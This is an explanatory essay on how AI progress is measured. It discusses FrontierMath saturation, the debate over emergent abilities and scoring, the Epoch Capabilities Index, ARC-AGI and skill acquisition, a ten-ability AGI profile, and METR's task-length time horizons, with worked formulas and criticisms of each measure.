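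There is no obvious way to average the records, because an Elo point, a degree Fahrenheit and a point of protein similarity have no common unit. Any total depends on how much weight each one gets. It would also leave out the ability to learn an unfamiliar task, which the "Levels of AGI" grid treats as part of generality. The tasks are also a biased sample. Grace expects easily measured skills to improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, it is easier to track how well speech recognition works in one fixed setting than to track the range of settings in which it works well.

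A narrow record can still be an early sign of wider progress if the method behind it is general. The best example is AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Grace quotes an email from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who wrote that Geoffrey Hinton's team, which built AlexNet, had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. LeCun attributed the result to a familiar kind of neural network running very efficiently on graphics chips. Other researchers could use the same approach for speech, language and games, so its success mattered beyond the ten-point gain in accuracy.

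### Tests with a ceiling

Before that competition, progress in machine learning looked more like a plateau than an exponential. Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy over several decades. Parsing programs, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, reached 90% accuracy in 1992 and only about 93% in 2008. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability, though he allowed for exceptions such as Hinton's work in vision.

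Some of this flattening happens because accuracy can't pass 100%. The curve must level off even if the systems are improving faster than ever. When the best systems all score near the maximum, their scores no longer show which is better, and researchers call the test saturated. Hernandez and Brown got around this in image recognition by fixing the score at AlexNet's level and tracking the computation needed to match it.

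FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, went through the whole cycle in 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the first and last scores in the table. The other scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

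| Model | Version of the test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch in July 2025 | original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | corrected | 97.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure up to 98% and calls the test saturated. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI also declared the tier saturated.

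A rise from 5% to 97.6% is a little over four doublings, or about one every three months. That rate can't be used to predict future scores, because the next doubling would take the score to 195%. The result is strong evidence that AI quickly became much better at difficult mathematics problems of this kind. It doesn't measure the growth rate of AI as a whole, or even of AI's ability in mathematics, since mathematical research also involves choosing questions and developing theories.

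The rise is also less regular than it looks in the table. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the original problems, across all tiers. Digital Applied reports that scores rose across the board, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Part of the climb from 38% to 88% therefore came from repairing the test. Only 43 problems remain in Tier 4, so each is worth more than two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

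OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. The available check shows no sign of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had kept private and 25% of those OpenAI could see, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When a test is saturated, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, as they have done with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The best score then drops from near 100% to near zero, although no model has become worse. Joining the curves for the two tests requires scores from the same models on both and an assumption about how much harder the new test is. Indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are attempts to do this systematically. Without such a link, a chart of successive tests shows a series of separate S-curves. Designers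 who want a test to last choose problems that current models can't solve, so a low first score partly reflects that choice. How steeply scores then rise depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a modest improvement in the models can take the score from very low to very high.

### How scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If such sudden gains are common, steady growth in computing power could produce very uneven progress in ability.

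In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these leaps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong token spoils the whole answer, much as one mistake spoils a long chain of steps. If the model gets each of L tokens right with probability p, again independently, its expected score is

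score = p^L

The table applies this to ten-token answers from six models, each ten percentage points better per token than the one before.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The middle column falls in a straight line, while the last column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. The first three models look equally incapable under all-or-nothing scoring, even though the third makes 40% fewer errors than the first. A small test exaggerates the effect further, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get none of 100 questions right and seem to lack the ability. So a sudden rise or a flat stretch on one test isn't enough to establish that progress has sped up or stopped.

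Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account by having four OpenAI models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared abruptly in the larger models. When the team rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, the improvement was smooth. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest model performed above chance.

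"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reviewed published claims of emergence, a sudden jump in ability as models grow. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, used one of two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice grade of right or wrong. For Google's LaMDA models, the paper replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. The paper also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

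In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, the original paper's lead author, accepted that some jumps vanish under softer scoring, but he gave three reasons for still taking emergence seriously. First, all-or-nothing scoring often measures what users care about, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. Second, some tasks kept a sharp bend even under softer measures, including one in which models had to convert text into the phonetic alphabet. Third, a smooth measure might in principle help researchers predict when an all-or-nothing score will take off, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. Schaeffer and colleagues could agree with the first point, which is about usefulness. The other two are more damaging to their account, because they raise the possibility that smooth progress is not always there to find and that finding it may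 not help with prediction.

Later experiments support Wei's view that some bends are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tracked their scores on 12 tests as their loss fell. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The bend remained when the team rescored the exam questions with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer. Scores rose gradually after the bend, so improvement started late but was not sudden. Loss can therefore fall steadily for a long time without any visible gain on a difficult test.

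Sudden jumps in ability can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition fall into two groups when given longer sums than they trained on. One group can handle them and the other can't, with few models in between. The split remains under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the average over many training runs can change gradually even when individual runs split in this way. A laboratory that trains only one very large model may therefore see or miss a jump partly by luck.

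The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't say in general which ones reflect a real change inside the model. Anyone reading a single test can address this by asking for a continuous score alongside the pass mark, and for separate results on easy and hard questions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. Even then, the curve describes progress on that test, and the same models' curve on another test may bend at a different point or not at all.

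## Measures of general ability

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so very few can measure progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Epoch AI developed with Google DeepMind researchers and DeepMind funding. The method adapts the statistics that examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams.

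### How the index combines benchmarks

Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is a logistic function of the difference between ability and difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

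Suppose there are four models, each two units more able than the one before. The first model's ability is 2.2 units below the difficulty of benchmark A. Benchmark B is four units harder than A, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Ability minus the difficulty of A | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2.2 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Second | −0.2 | 45% | 1.5% |
| Third | 1.8 | 86% | 10% |
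| Fourth | 3.8 | 98% | 45% |

The gains in ability are all equal, but progress appears to have nearly stopped by the fourth model if we look only at benchmark A, and to have just begun if we look only at B. The third model links the two tests because it has an informative score on both.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer program adjusts them together with the slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four results. They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so the steady rise over time that they found was not built in. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of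 plausible values for each model.

Real benchmarks differ a good deal in slope, or how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement can therefore produce a fast rise on one test and a slow rise on the other.

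### What a straight line in the index means

The benchmark scores determine the models' abilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This makes GPT-5's ECI 15% higher, but with anchors of 30 and 50 it would be 67% higher. Temperature in Celsius has the same limitation, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless because it would depend on the choice of anchors.

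Differences between scores are more useful than individual scores. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, though it warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it.

Rescaling can also turn the index's straight line into an exponential curve, as it can with the logarithm of task length. Suppose we define a new ability A = e^C and a new difficulty B = e^D. The formula becomes

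score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores as before. Any straight line in C is an exponential curve in A, and no benchmark result could favour one description over the other. A straight line in the ECI is steady growth on this particular scale. It doesn't show that "intelligence" is growing linearly, or that it is growing exponentially.

Unlike the ECI, the odds of success have a natural zero. A score of 80% means odds of four to one. As with Elo ratings in chess, each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark by a constant factor, e^α, where α varies by benchmark. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the odds double about every three months on ARC-AGI and about every seven months on WeirdML. Both exponential trends follow from the same linear rise in the index, so even the odds don't provide a single doubling time for general ability. When the index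 launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

A sudden change of pace is better evidence, because stretching the scale smoothly can't create a kink in the line.

### Faster growth since 2024

The table shows some of the models that held the ECI record when they came out, based on data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
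|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The record barely moved in the year after GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. That rise has been nearly linear, with no record-holder much more than two points off the trend line.

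In one small test, a line through the record scores up to June 2026 predicted a score of 165.3 in early September. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at that time, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The index rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than the recent rate because the earlier trend starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of its contemporaries. In Epoch AI's data, the best model from any other company by the end of June 2023 was Google's PaLM 2-L, with a score of 115. Starting from such a high point flattens the earlier trend, which makes the speed-up look larger.

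Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up more thoroughly. It added an earlier model, GPT-3.5, to the ECI record and examined three other measures: the logarithm of the task lengths measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models; an index built from several mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, the analysts fitted eight curves to the early part of the record, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data well.

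Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions for the ECI, task length and mathematics. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools, while recent training has concentrated on other kinds of work. But only about a year of the results came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

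The three measures that showed progress speeding up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check answers, so it is practical to train a model by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks. The case for faster progress is therefore good in these two fields but much weaker for general ability.

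### Whether one number captures generality

A single score is a fair summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that would explain the correlations among many tests. People's scores on almost all mental tests are positively correlated, and psychologists call the common element the general factor.

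Language models show a similar pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found that the scores were positively correlated, with a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the general factor represents intelligence or only achievement, which is what a school exam might measure.

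Ryan Burnell and three colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the results better than one. The two findings are compatible, because separate factors can be correlated, but Burnell's implies that a single score discards useful information.

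Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about its own data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The main dimension of variation in scores was general capability. The second was a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at tasks involving many actions and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues had also noticed signs of this pattern. Their one-number formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a software repair test and overestimated several Claude models' scores on a test of identifying places from photographs.

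A strong general factor is weaker evidence of generality than it sounds. It describes how models differ from one another, and newer, larger models tend to do better on nearly every test. It doesn't show that any model can do everything. For example, if no model could remember a conversation from last week, they would all score zero on a test of that ability. The test would then correlate with nothing and have no influence on the general factor, however important the ability was.

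Epoch AI also publishes scores for particular fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the main index and re-estimates each model's ability from the tests in one field. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the best model depends on the kind of work. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

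Leads of two or three points are close to the measurement error, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the advantage in software engineering across most generations of Claude, so the pattern is not just noise in one model's scores. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, as the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall level. These field scores can't show whether mathematics or software engineering is improving faster, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the main index.

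The choice of tests also limits what the index can detect. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the new model beat most systems built specifically to control robots. A general-purpose model overtaking specialised ones at their own task is good evidence of growing breadth, but an index reflects this only if it includes such tests. The same release improved much less on a coding test, from 56.3% to 69.9%, and was still behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows.

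Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Developers can still train their models with popular tests in mind, which would inflate the index. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. A high score still doesn't guarantee competence at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

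### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, raised a more basic objection to such scores in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Even a narrow system, such as a chess program, can perform superbly at its task this way.

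Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. Suppose two systems with the same initial knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. A test of skill would rate them equally, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. The ECI can't make this distinction, because a higher score could mean that a model is better at learning or that its developers trained it on more material resembling the tests.

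To measure learning, Chollet designed the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The puzzles used for official scoring are not public, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

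Language models made little progress on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for about four years. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its designers tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 people and kept the ones that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The leading models scored in single digits at first, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% in February 2026.

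ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Learning a game this way is closer to Chollet's idea of acquiring a skill than solving a puzzle that comes with examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says people can solve all the games. The best result it recorded for an AI model was 0.5% at launch and 30% in July.

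In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which lets the model reuse earlier work by preserving its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensing long histories. This harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the default. OpenAI cites the higher score as evidence that Astra has saturated the test. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower score to compare models on equal terms and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

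People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so a set-up that discards the model's reasoning may underestimate how well it can learn a game. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable supporting software, while the lower one allows a fairer comparison with other models. The gap of 37 percentage points between two runs of the same model makes it hard to attribute either score to the model alone.

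Neither score fully tests Chollet's definition, which also takes account of earlier experience. Even if the exact games are new to a model, its developers may have trained it on many similar ones. A person who learns a game in a few minutes may have had much less relevant practice. AI has done less well on other tests of learning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, and reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience. Astra was released two months later, so the result may already be out of date.

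### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adds up scores for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, to get its overall percentages. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
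| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose, so the improvement was broad. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. The other three scores did not change, including long-term memory storage, which here means continuing to learn from new experience and retaining it. Both models scored zero on it. A model with this gap can answer difficult questions in many subjects but can't learn a job over several months as a new employee would.

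How much progress the profile shows depends on how we combine the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them with equal weights, and the total more than doubles. If general ability requires every part, the lowest score determines the result, and it was zero in both years. Multiplying the scores would also give zero for both models. Equal weights are only one possible choice, and the theory of human abilities does not determine how much a gain in mathematics should compensate for a lack of memory.

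Like the ECI, the profile uses a scale chosen by its designers, but it still shows where models are weak. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath results could not raise the mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Further progress on this measure has to come from abilities where models are still weak. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter condenses the history of a game, which may help a model keep track of a long session, but this is a much smaller achievement than remembering what it learned weeks earlier and building on it.

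## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon uses a natural unit, an hour of skilled human work, unlike the ECI and the ten-part profile. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and its chart is now the usual evidence for calling AI progress exponential.

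### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted to compare models as different as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No single benchmark covered that range. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and used human working time as their common scale. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, gives the make-up of the original 170 tasks:

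| Set | Tasks | Time a person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | about 1 minute to 30 hours | mostly software engineering, with some simple research |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours or more | complex AI research and development |

Looking up facts in Wikipedia is one of the easier kinds of task. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a much harder one, which is to write software that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any twice. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do this.

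METR first times people on each task and takes the average of the successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of human time:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log₂ H as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long the task takes people.

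Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the model's 50% time horizon is two doublings up, at one hour, which is the halfway point on a logarithmic axis. The same two results give a β of about 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time | Predicted success |
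|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. A one-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in an hour. This model fails a third of the half-hour tasks and succeeds at some that take a person a full working day.

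Finally, METR plots each model's time horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From seconds to more than 16 hours

The March 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only six models. A month later METR tested OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models, and both were above the trend line.

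The first five horizons in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
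| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1 the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to GPT-5 it doubled in less than four months, and from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 in three.

METR changed its tasks twice during 2026. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which removed some flawed tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it extended the trend back to 2019 by combining its old estimates for those models with the new ones for later models. This hybrid trend had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as with the original tasks, though the points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

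The second change came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added a new set of tasks called TH2 and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

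| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3x |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10x |

Over three years, growth of 3.3x a year multiplies the horizon by about 36, and growth of 10x a year by 1,000. The 89-day figure is the least reliable, because it covers the shortest period and predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, gives a doubling time of 129 days after the correction, almost the same as the earlier figure for the period since 2023.

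The apparent acceleration in early 2026 is also less certain than the table of models suggests. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. If we take GPT-5's three hours as exact, the low end would mean a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the original trend, and the high end would mean a doubling every six weeks.

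The interval is so wide because METR can only locate a model's horizon between tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks available, so it failed too few to show where its success rate fell below half. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. METR later gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the 1.1 tasks.

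### Why "exponential" became the usual word

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law and reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. Charts of separate benchmarks could not be used this way because each curve ended near 100%, whereas a time horizon can keep growing from one hour to two hours, a day or a month.

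The record is also long enough for "exponential" to be a meaningful description. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the version of the chart for 80% success, in which task length rises from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Mythos Preview, or roughly twelve doublings in six years. On a logarithmic axis, the points lie close to a straight line.

Task length has no upper limit, but any set of tasks has a longest one, so METR has to keep finding longer tasks. Timing people on these becomes slow and expensive. A reliable average for a month-long task would need several testers, each working for about a month.

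METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which may not be true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced it with a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, fitted to the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

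This mainly affects how to read the middle of the chart. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls within the flat stretch, so that tenfold gain probably overstates how much the models improved. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours does not have this problem. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their horizon estimates and METR's against results they had held back, theirs also predicted success and failure better.

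Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but makes a more basic objection, that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. He points out that language models have failed at some things people do in seconds, such as circling every letter r in the word "strawberry". He is right that human time can't predict whether a model will succeed at any particular task. But the time horizon only requires success to become less likely, on average, as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian's curve supports this for tasks longer than half an hour, at least within METR's collection, but gives little support for it between 2 and 30 minutes.

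### The link to the Epoch Capabilities Index

The rough match between five ECI points and one doubling of task length provides a simple conversion between the two measures. Naam reports that it held for the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. As a formula,

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in ECI / 5)

If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. At 14 points a year, it doubles about every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. Because the ECI draws on about 40 benchmarks, this agreement on the recent pace provides some reassurance about METR's small set of tasks. But both measures rely heavily on work that computers can check, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that general ability is growing at this rate.

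People also now use the conversion instead of measuring time horizons directly. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Estimates like this assume that the five-point rule still holds for models more capable than those it came from. If each doubling took seven points at that level, a 15-point gain would multiply the horizon by 4.4 instead of 8.

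### Few long tasks and few testers

The longest tasks influence recent results the most, but the evidence for their lengths is the weakest. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR also acknowledges that the trend depends on the mix of tasks.

Even if the human times were perfect, 31 tasks would be a small sample. If a model's true success rate on tasks of a certain length is 50%, its result on a random sample of 31 could easily fall anywhere between 32% and 68%. On the curve in the worked example, an 18-point error would make the estimated horizon about half or double its true value. The additional long tasks narrowed METR's confidence intervals, but the intervals remained wide.

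Witkin's main complaint is that METR timed too few people, with the same professional connections, to generalise to all software engineers. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mostly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and each attempted about four tasks. The time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin also objects that METR paid the engineers by the hour, which rewarded slow work.

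His point about pay is weaker than it sounds, because METR also paid a bonus for success and a larger one for the fastest successful attempt. If an engineer earned $80 an hour on a task that took people five hours on average, working an hour longer than necessary would bring in another $80, but finishing first would bring in a $400 bonus. His point about the sample is stronger, because three engineers can differ greatly in speed, and METR's friends and former colleagues may not be typical of the profession.

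The choice of testers affects the horizons much more than the doubling time. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the doubling time, but not by much when it is measured over several years. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 5.4 months, or 15% longer.

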